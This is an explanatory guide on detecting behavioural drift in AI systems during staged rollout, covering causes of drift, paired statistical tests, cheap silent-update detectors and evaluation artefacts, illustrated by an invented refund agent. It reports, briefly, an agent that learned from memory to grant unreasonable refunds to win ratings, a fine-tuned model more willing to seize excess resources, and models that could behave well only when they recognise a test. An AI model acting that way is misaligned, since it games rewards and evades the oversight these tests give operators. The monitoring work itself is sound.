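# Detecting behavioural drift in AI systems and using the evidence in staged rollout

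## What behavioural drift is

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an AI system responds to comparable inputs, measured against a recorded baseline. The idea matters most to organisations that use a large language model (a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it) for a regular task. They usually test the system before release, and the results describe the system as it was then. Afterwards an engineer may reword its instructions, or the system may store notes on past cases that affect how it handles new ones. The company that hosts the model may also make a silent update, changing the model without telling anyone and keeping the old name. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide for businesses, that such an update can make a system fail tests it once passed, although nobody has touched the code.

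### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and checks the refund policy. Then it pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to a member of staff. The shop, the agent and every figure about them are invented.

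The agent's behaviour is what it does with a given request: the reply it writes, the tools it calls and the state in which it leaves the shop's records. The reply may not match the tool calls or the records. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked when the database may hold no reservation. Likewise, if the shop's agent politely refuses to make a payment but then makes it, its behaviour counts as a payment.

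To measure behaviour, the shop builds an evaluation suite, which is a fixed set of test scenarios with a fixed way of scoring the agent's handling of each. The suite contains 200 requests, and the policy entitles the customer to a refund in 100 of them. Because the same request can produce different responses on different runs, the shop runs each one five times. In March the agent pays in 480 of the 500 runs where it should, and in 20 of the 500 where it should not. The shop files these results as its baseline, together with the model version, instructions, tools, stored memory and settings that produced them. Without these configuration details, nobody could later work out what had changed.

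In June the shop runs the same 200 requests, and the agent now pays in 45 of the 500 runs where it should not. If the figure stays near 45 when the shop repeats the test, and the scoring is the same as in March, the agent has drifted. "Lasting" here means that the change persists across repeated runs until something alters the system again.

The shop started the agent on 5% of requests with a limit of $20 per refund, and it plans to raise both. This is a staged rollout, a release in steps that expose the agent to more users, traffic, tools or systems. Drift complicates a staged rollout because the agent's behaviour may change between steps, so the results that justified one step may no longer apply at the next.

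### Where drift comes from

The model itself can change. Fine-tuning, which is further training on one subject, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and can shift its behaviour on other subjects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. He then asked it non-medical questions about whether it would take more resources or access than a task needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it declined to do so about as often as a copy trained only on correct answers, but with reasoning switched off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the reasoning setting belongs in the baseline along with the weights.

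A system's behaviour can also change when its operator edits the system prompt, the standing text placed ahead of every conversation. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

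The serving infrastructure, which passes requests to the model, can change what users receive even when the weights and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025. A load balancing change on 29 August increased the affected traffic, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). At the initial rate, 1,000 test requests would have hit the fault about eight times on average, which is easy to overlook.

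An agent's behaviour can also drift when it builds and reuses its own tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical data, where it left in age and postal code, which could be used to identify patients. This was one of a handful of hand-made cases, so it shows that such drift can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

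Stored memory is the source of drift closest to the invented shop example. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that kept a record of past cases, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The test used only ten queries and simulated customers, but one highly rated mistake was enough to change the agent's behaviour without any change to its weights or prompt. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of failure, includes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to parcels the customer signed for. It also includes an agent that errs in the other direction, reading a forum's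 claim about people who return many goods and then automatically declining their requests.

A change in the mix of users is harder to classify. Suppose the invented shop holds a Christmas sale, and many new customers ask for refunds on clothes they have already worn. The agent will pay a smaller share of requests even if it treats each kind of request exactly as before. This is not drift, because the inputs are no longer comparable. The agent has drifted if the new customers' cases fill its memory and it begins to answer the old kinds of request differently.

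### What can be mistaken for drift

Chance is the most common cause of differences that look like drift but aren't. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. The March version, run twice, gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and the June version to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed. Without the two smaller figures, we couldn't tell whether the 27% was more than chance. Kaplan made the same kind of check on his questions about self-interest and found that two samples from one unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A statistical test formally compares an observed gap with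 the gaps that an unchanged system produces.

Older work on machine learning has two terms that sound similar, data drift and concept drift. Write *x* for a request, *y* for the correct decision and *a* for what the agent does:

- Data drift is a change in *p(x)*, the mix of requests that arrive. The Christmas sale is an example.
- Concept drift is a change in *p(y | x)*, the correct decision for a given request. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, a request on day 45 deserves a different answer from before.
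- Behavioural drift is a change in *q(a | x)*, what the agent does with a given request.

The share of all requests that the agent pays is the sum over *x* of *p(x) q(pay | x)*, so live figures depend on both *p(x)* and *q(pay | x)*. In the March baseline, the agent pays 96% of the refunds it should and 4% of those it should not. If 80% of customers are entitled to a refund, it pays 77.6% of requests. If only half are entitled, it pays 50%, even though the agent has not changed. Classical monitoring could often treat the model as fixed and track changes in the world. With a hosted language model, both can change, and a fixed evaluation suite helps because it holds *p(x)* constant.

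An announced version change is an event with a date, whereas drift is a difference in results. A new version may behave just like the old one on every test request, and behaviour can shift under an unchanged version number, as it did for the misrouted Sonnet 4 requests. When a new version is announced, the shop can run its suite on it before adopting it, and can record a new baseline if the results are acceptable.

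Finally, a system can change during one long conversation or task, for example by losing sight of its original goal or sliding into another persona. This change depends on the text already in the conversation, so it disappears when a new one starts, whereas behavioural drift remains. In an experiment close to persona drift, Kaplan put 100 medical exchanges before each test question, written as though the model had given the answers, and compared the effect of harmful answers with that of correct ones. He lists the result among comparisons that showed little or no drift, in a set-up that would detect a shift of 2.5 points on self-interest four times in five. That is mildly reassuring about exposure to bad examples. But the model had its reasoning switched on, which had also hidden most of the drift from fine-tuning, and the experiment did not test whether an agent keeps to its goal over a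 long task.

A change to a product can also cause behaviour to change within a session. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped an efficiency change to Claude Code that contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, and users saw the agent become forgetful as the session went on. The bug affected new sessions in the same way until it was fixed on 10 April. A test suite made up only of short conversations could not have found it.

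### The prime-number dispute

In the best-known study of drift, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 on several tasks, including saying whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Fortune (2023). Many readers took the GPT-4 result as proof that the model had become less able.

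In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 called almost every number prime in March and composite in June, while GPT-3.5 had made the opposite switch. They interpreted this as all four versions guessing equally badly, with only their usual guess changing.

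Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June result supports the critics. The model answered "composite" for nearly 99% of the numbers, and the published breakdown implies that it was right on 2.4% of the primes, the same as before. Its June score rose from 2.4% on the original test to 51.1% on the revised one because the questions changed.

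The March result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. A model that calls every number prime should score about 50% on the balanced set, but GPT-4 scored 84.0%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, roughly four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. One of Chen and colleagues' transcripts shows the March version rejecting 16450 as a prime because it is even. The March version therefore seems to have recognised easy composites that the June version got right only because it answered "composite" by default.

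The prompt asked the models to think step by step, and GPT-4's response to that instruction also changed. In March it followed the instruction, with answers averaging 638 characters, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June its answers averaged 4 characters and the instruction made no real difference to its accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the loss of step-by-step answers, and added that even the longer answers tended to list the possible divisors without dividing by them.

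The two sides disagreed about capability, meaning what a model can do under some prompt, as distinct from behaviour, which is what it does under the prompt it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capabilities come mainly from the long and expensive first phase of training, which developers do not repeat for a given model, while regular fine-tuning reshapes behaviour and can bring out a capability or suppress it. A lower score on a fixed test suite is therefore evidence of changed behaviour. To show lost capability, someone would also have to try other prompts and find that none of them restored the earlier performance. The dispute does not affect the definition of drift, which does not depend on capability. GPT-4 answered the same questions differently in June, and the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

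The dispute also shows why the invented shop's test suite included requests that the agent should decline. If the suite had contained only valid claims, an agent that had started paying everybody would appear to have improved. Anthropic also advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

### Drift without harm

Some of the changes that Chen and colleagues measured count as drift under the definition, even though most operators would consider them improvements. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers put the same questions inside a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), the rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June.

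Other changes were good or bad depending on who received the output. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that display neatly in a chat window but cause errors when run as code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, against 52% in March. People reading the answers in a chat window therefore got better code, but a company whose software fed the answers straight into another program had that software break, even though the model could still write working code.

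A stable average can also hide many changes in individual answers. On questions from a medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between March and June, while 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of those changes were due to chance, but the new version also corrected old mistakes and made new ones. The refund agent's overall error rate could likewise stay steady while its errors shift to a different group of customers. Whether that shift is harmful depends on the shop's policy and on who those customers are, so it cannot be judged from the drift measurement alone.

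## Comparing a system with its earlier self

An operator who suspects drift must judge whether chance could explain the difference between the baseline results and the new ones. Chance affects the comparison because the model may answer the same request differently on another run, and because the requests in an evaluation suite are only a sample of those that real users send.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

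Suppose the shop in the invented example enlarges its suite to 400 scenarios and runs each one once. The agent passes a scenario if it does what the refund policy requires, and it passes 360 of them, or 90%. Another 400 scenarios of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error expresses how far such figures typically fall from the true rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent scenarios, it is

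SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the shop, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, from about 87% to 93%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

The formula fails when the results are not independent. In the March baseline, the agent wrongly paid in 20 of 500 runs, and using *n* = 500 gives a standard error of 0.9 points. But those runs came from only 100 requests. If the same four requests produced all 20 errors, the shop effectively has only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is about 2.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the same problem in public benchmarks. DROP, for example, has several questions about each passage, and grouping the questions by passage tripled its standard error. A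 refund suite has the same weakness if its author wrote 40 stories and varied each one ten times.

For repeated runs, Miller's remedy is to average the runs of each request first and count each average as one observation. With *K* runs per request, the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) is then

(*B* + *W* / *K*) / *n*

where *B* is how much the requests differ in difficulty and *W* is the average randomness in the handling of a single request. Extra runs shrink only *W*. If difficulty is spread evenly from hopeless to trivial, two runs per request instead of one cut the variance by a third, six runs cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs, the shop gains more by writing new requests.

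The extra runs are also better evidence about the requests tested than about requests in general. Wrong payments rose from 20 to 45 of 500 runs between March and June. Suppose they came from four requests in March and nine in June, each of which the agent got wrong all five times. The agent has then almost certainly changed how it handles at least five requests, because chance is very unlikely to turn five correct runs into five wrong ones on all of them. It is much less certain that its error rate has risen across everything customers might ask, because the evidence for that is only a handful of requests out of 100.

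Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can even make the score noisier. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove. A simpler reason for the shop to leave the setting alone is that its customers deal with the agent at the normal temperature.

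### Pairing the results

A month later the agent passes 350 of the same 400 scenarios, a fall from 90% to 87.5%. An unpaired test treats the two results as if they came from different scenarios. The standard error of the difference is √(1.50² + 1.65²) = 2.23 points, so the fall of 2.5 points gives *z* = 2.5/2.23 = 1.1. This is well within the usual thresholds of ±1.96, which *z* falls outside in only about 5% of comparisons if nothing has changed.

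The shop used the same scenarios both times, however, and the unpaired test makes no use of that. Some scenarios are hard and some are easy, and this variation affects both months alike. McNemar's test removes it by counting only the scenarios whose result changed. If *b* scenarios newly fail and *c* newly pass, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The reasoning is that an unchanged agent's random variation should turn passes into failures about as often as failures into passes, so the changed results should split like tosses of a fair coin. Two versions of the invented case show how much the split matters:

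| | 13 newly fail, 3 newly pass | 30 newly fail, 20 newly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in pass rate | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Unpaired *z* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| McNemar's *z* | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Scenarios with a changed result | 4% | 12.5% |
| 95% interval for the fall | 0.6 to 4.4 points | −1.0 to 6.0 points |

In the first version, the shop has fairly good evidence of a change that the unpaired test missed. The formula is approximate with only 16 changed results, but an exact coin-toss calculation still gives only a 2% chance of a split at least that uneven. In the second version, many more results changed, in both directions, and chance would often produce a net change as large as the same loss of ten passes.

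Miller's paired method takes the difference in score on each scenario and computes the standard error of the average difference. It gives almost the same two values of *z*. It also works when a score is the share of five runs that passed, whereas McNemar's test requires a pass or fail on each scenario.

An operator can also use the standard error to work out, before any drift occurs, the smallest change the suite could detect. By convention, this is the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the system has not changed. It equals about 2.8 standard errors. For the shop's 400 scenarios, it is 2.8 points with the stable results in the first version of the example and 4.9 points with the less stable results in the second. In Miller's worked example, which uses plausible but made-up variances, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent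 questions.

The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library that applies these methods to test results, describes them as decades old. It also notes that a model's results can differ between two runs of a test by more than the published gap between two models, which is usually reported without a standard error.

### Counting changed outcomes

A pass rate doesn't identify the requests that the agent now handles differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing a deployed system's usefulness against its costs and risks, propose a statistic for this:

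*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* of the system chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. *D* is the probability that the next version chooses a different type, and an operator estimates it as the share of test requests on which the two versions' outcome types differ. The refund agent can pay, decline or refer the case to staff. If it passes a test whenever it chooses the right one of these, *D* is at least 4% in the first version of the example and at least 12.5% in the second. *D* could be higher, because an agent that switches from wrongly declining a claim to wrongly referring it changes its outcome but not its score.

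Abbas and colleagues use *D* to find the requests that somebody should inspect. They do not treat a nonzero value as a failure, since an update may change outcomes for the better. They also note that *D* does not detect a change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. If the refund agent still pays a claim but now pays $18 instead of $12, *D* doesn't change. They therefore recommend using it together with a task-specific score for correctness.

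Another difficulty is that the definition assumes a version gives one outcome per request, but a random system can give different outcomes for the same request. If an agent pays a borderline claim nine times in ten, two runs on that claim will give different outcomes 18% of the time. The shop therefore also needs to compute *D* between two runs of the March version, and check whether *D* between versions is higher. *RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how much higher it tends to be in practice.

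### Detecting a silent update

Scored scenarios are slow to write and can be expensive to run. An operator worried about silent updates may want a cheaper test that can run daily or hourly. One family of tests checks whether the model's text still comes from the same probability distribution as before, without scoring its correctness.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the general method. The tester collects completions of the same prompts from a reference model and from the service under test, then measures how far apart the two collections are. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, needs a rule for how similar two pieces of text are. The rule that worked best was also very simple: count the positions at which both texts have the same token (a word or part of a word). The discrepancy is then

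average similarity within the first collection + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both collections come from the same distribution, texts from different collections are about as alike as texts from the same collection, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester can run a permutation test, which means shuffling the texts between the two collections many times and recomputing the result each time.

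The researchers tried the test on models they had altered, either by storing the weights at lower precision to save money or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions of each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected the alteration in about three out of four trials. It detected the mildest alteration, a reduction to 16-bit precision, much less often. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. An audit cost less than a dollar even on the most expensive service.

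Those audits compared each service with published weights at one moment. To detect drift, an operator would use the service's own earlier output as the reference. A difference in distribution is only a rough guide to a difference in quality. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the difference in distribution and the gap in accuracy (*R*² = 0.39).

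Audits that cost a dollar each become expensive when run hourly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduced the cost by using the log probabilities that some services return alongside the text. A model assigns a probability to every candidate for its next token, and a service may report the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these values. The values vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because the hardware and the other requests in the same batch affect them. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests, takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from the two periods and applies a permutation test.

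The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by adding noise to the weights, deleting some weights or fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps. The table gives the results. The detection score is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection score (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
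|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions with known answers | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| String-similarity test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking has a small overall lead over the algebra questions, and their intervals overlap. Its advantage is clearer for very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and the string test required the deletion of half. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that moves the weights much less.

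The team then followed 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. It had no independent record of actual changes, so it set a very high detection threshold, 12 standard deviations above the recent average. When it asked some of the providers about the changes, two did not reply and two others declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks superficial, because the labels of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The figures are good evidence that hosted models change without notice, but they don't measure how often users were worse off.

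Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a slight change in its weights makes no visible difference. On a tied prompt, it sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and a slight change can break the tie. To find such prompts, the method sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that gave more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. The paper reports accuracy comparable to the log-probability method, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method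 that relies on text alone.

A related test checks whether companies that resell access to other firms' models have substituted a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the pattern of choices identifies them. Five questions and 250 requests were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 models, at $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. But changing the system prompt or the sampling settings could also trigger the test when the model was the same, so a positive result does not establish the cause.

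These methods suit a team that wants an inexpensive alarm and will follow it up with the full evaluation suite. The absence of an alarm is less informative. The refund agent can drift because of what it has stored in memory while the hosted model stays the same, and a test that sends the letter "x" to the model would not involve that memory. Such a test would also be unlikely to detect a fault that affects few requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first.

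### Measuring the precision of a drift test

Kaplan, whose fine-tuned medical models appeared earlier, designed his test to show how small a change it could have detected, which most reports of drift leave out. His main test of self-interest has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. He treats the questions as the independent units because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. An LLM judge, a language model used to score another system's outputs, sorts each reply into a category, and the aligned rate is the share of replies in the desired category. Kaplan compares the aligned rates of two models question by question.

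In a first check of the test itself, each of 40 model configurations answered every question in two independent rounds, so the true difference between rounds was zero. On self-interest, the measured differences averaged 0.6 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Any operator can run this null test by running the baseline twice.

He then checked that the test responds to drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on sets of medical answers in which between 0% and 100% were harmful. He compared each model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning. With reasoning switched off, the aligned rate on self-interest fell by 5 points when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 15 points when half were, and 43 points when all were.

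The smallest shift that the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for the same model with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The figure was lowest for Qwen with reasoning on because it gave the aligned answer around 95% of the time, so its answers varied little. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because the judge contributed 2% to 16% of the noise and the models' own randomness contributed most of the rest.

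Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. An operator worried mainly about an uncommon but serious mistake will not detect a small rise in its frequency with a few hundred scenarios.

Kaplan tested two small open models and caused all of the drift himself by fine-tuning, so he has not shown how the test performs on a provider's unannounced update. Readings of one unmodified model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Running the baseline twice in one afternoon could miss this variation, so it would be better to spread the runs over several days. The questions are also recognisable as test questions. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, but the method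 would fail on a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### Testing each kind of risk separately

Kaplan's preliminary run shows that a single overall score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. The model trained on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower than the unmodified one on seven kinds of behaviour combined, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on self-interest alone.

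*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) builds this concern into a procedure for companies that depend on hosted models. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its application. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of risk they cover and scores each group separately. If any group falls below its threshold, the company reviews the update before adopting it. In the paper's example, a programming assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, its structured output must always be valid, and its code must never breach a security rule. A contract for the refund agent might allow a few valid claims to go to staff unnecessarily but set a much stricter limit on payments outside the policy. The refund agent's 13 new failures would then count very differently depending on which group they fell into.

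The trial of this procedure was small. It used 25 prompts in three groups and ran each three to five times on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, with people entering the prompts by hand through the public website. Login and database code stayed stable across models, while structured output changed more, with some versions returning empty data or adding unrequested text. An average could plausibly hide problems like these. The trial shows that a small team can carry out the steps, but not how often the procedure would catch a harmful update or raise a false alarm.

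Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they also found that identical prompts could pass on one run and fail on another, and with three to five runs per prompt, chance explains the result at least as well. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, five runs will miss it about a third of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that the right number of runs is an open question.

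Grouping also makes the results less precise. If the shop divides its 400 scenarios into ten equal groups, each has 40, and the standard error of a 90% pass rate rises from 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Testing each group separately also makes false alarms more likely. If the groups are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The shop can limit both problems by defining only a few groups, putting more scenarios into those where errors do the most harm, and requiring stronger evidence from each test. Repeating the whole comparison every week raises the chance of a false alarm in a similar way.

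### Significance and sameness

A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but it may still be too small to matter. Suppose the shop had 40,000 scenarios, of which 850 newly failed and 750 newly passed. McNemar's test gives *z* = 2.5, the same as for 13 new failures and 3 new passes, but the pass rate has fallen by only 0.25 percentage points. Log-probability tracking is an extreme case, since it can detect a single step of fine-tuning that no customer would notice.

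Whether a change matters depends on how many cases it affects and how much harm it does in each. If 1,000 requests a day reach the refund agent and they resemble the suite, a fall of 2.5 points means 25 more mistakes a day, and *z* is the same whatever kind of mistakes they are. If all of them were wrongful refunds at the $20 limit, the shop would lose $500 a day. If they were refusals of valid claims, customers would bear the loss, and the shop might not hear about it for weeks.

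The opposite mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". When 30 scenarios newly failed and 20 newly passed, the result was not significant, but the 95% interval ran from an improvement of 1 point to a fall of 6, which is more than twice the fall considered above. A smaller suite would widen the interval, so an operator who treats every non-significant result as a pass can make almost any update look safe by testing it on too few scenarios.

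Evidence that a system has stayed the same has to come from the interval. Kaplan reports each null result with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the shop's 30 and 20, that range is ±5.4 points, so the shop could not claim that the agent had stayed within 5 points of its baseline. Before looking at the results, the shop also has to decide how large a fall it would tolerate, which is a business decision that a test cannot settle. Kaplan calculated his own bounds, and chose the ±5 points he plots them against, after his experiments.

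Even a narrow bound applies only to the configuration tested. Kaplan's bound of ±3 points for the model whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice applies only with reasoning on, which masked the model's drift.

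## When the test changes and not the system

The methods above compare an agent with its earlier self, which works only if the shop measures it the same way each time. A change in the test scenarios, the software that runs them, the judge that marks the results or the formula that combines the marks into one score can look like drift in the agent.

Marking refunds is straightforward, because a program can compare the shop's records with its policy. Suppose the shop also wants to know whether the agent explains its decisions accurately, and uses an LLM judge to accept or reject each explanation. The judge accepts 92% of them in July and 86% in August. Either the agent has got worse at explaining or the judge has got stricter, and the shop can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

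### A judge whose results reversed

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a case in which the same experiment, with the same named judge, gave opposite results a month apart. An agent answers questions using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step or arguing from first principles. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares each answer with a standard one, and the agent then uses winning strategies more often and losing ones less. Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. He measured this with a coupling coefficient:

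γ = ‖*w*(A→B) − *w*(B)‖ / ‖*w*(B)‖

Here *w*(B) is the list of strategy weights after training on task type B alone, and *w*(A→B) is the list after training on A and then B. If γ is 0, the earlier training on A made no difference. Liu counts a γ above 0.5 as strong coupling.

In May 2026 Liu ran the experiment eight times and got an average of 1.176, with individual runs between 0.74 and 1.74. In June he ran it eight more times with the same protocol and endpoint name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got exactly 0 every time. He concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large for chance, but he did not rule out other causes.

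His requests went through a proxy service, api2d, so the change could have come from a fault at the proxy or from a different model served under the same name. On 27 June he repeated the experiment through another service, DMXAPI, and found strong coupling again. If OpenAI had updated the model, it must have reversed the update within weeks or applied it to only some routes. The paper calls the DMXAPI run an official API replication but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one.

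The zeros are also suspicious. The agent picks its strategies at random, so even a judge with weak preferences should leave slightly different weights after different training. All eight runs gave exactly zero, which would happen if the weights never moved, for instance because the software could not read the judge's replies. Liu says he verified the protocol and the endpoint name, but does not report checking for such a failure. In a separate calibration test, he discards a GPT-4o result in which all the weights were equal, calling it a data artefact.

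The audit is therefore good evidence that a measurement can reverse while the judge's name stays the same, but only weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model. An operator in Liu's position would have had to distrust the June figures whether or not the model had changed.

### Changes in the formula or the harness

Sometimes the marks stay the same and only the arithmetic changes. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. It gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

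*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

In this formula, *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a term that penalised steep curves. METR (2026) explains that the term was a mistake and that removing it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones, although the models' behaviour had not changed.

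In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's record became strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which someone tracking only the horizon would have mistaken for a decline. The horizon fell because the failures had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% sooner.

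METR could recompute the results for every model because it had the outcomes of the individual attempts. The shop needs to keep the same kind of record. If it decides in September to count an unnecessary referral to staff as half a pass, it can also apply the new rule to the March runs if it stored what the agent did in each run and not just the pass rate.

A harness, the software that presents a test to a model and carries out the model's actions, can have a much larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and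 condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, maximum effort for the 62.7% and high effort for the 99.9%. Matching the settings gives a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
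| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

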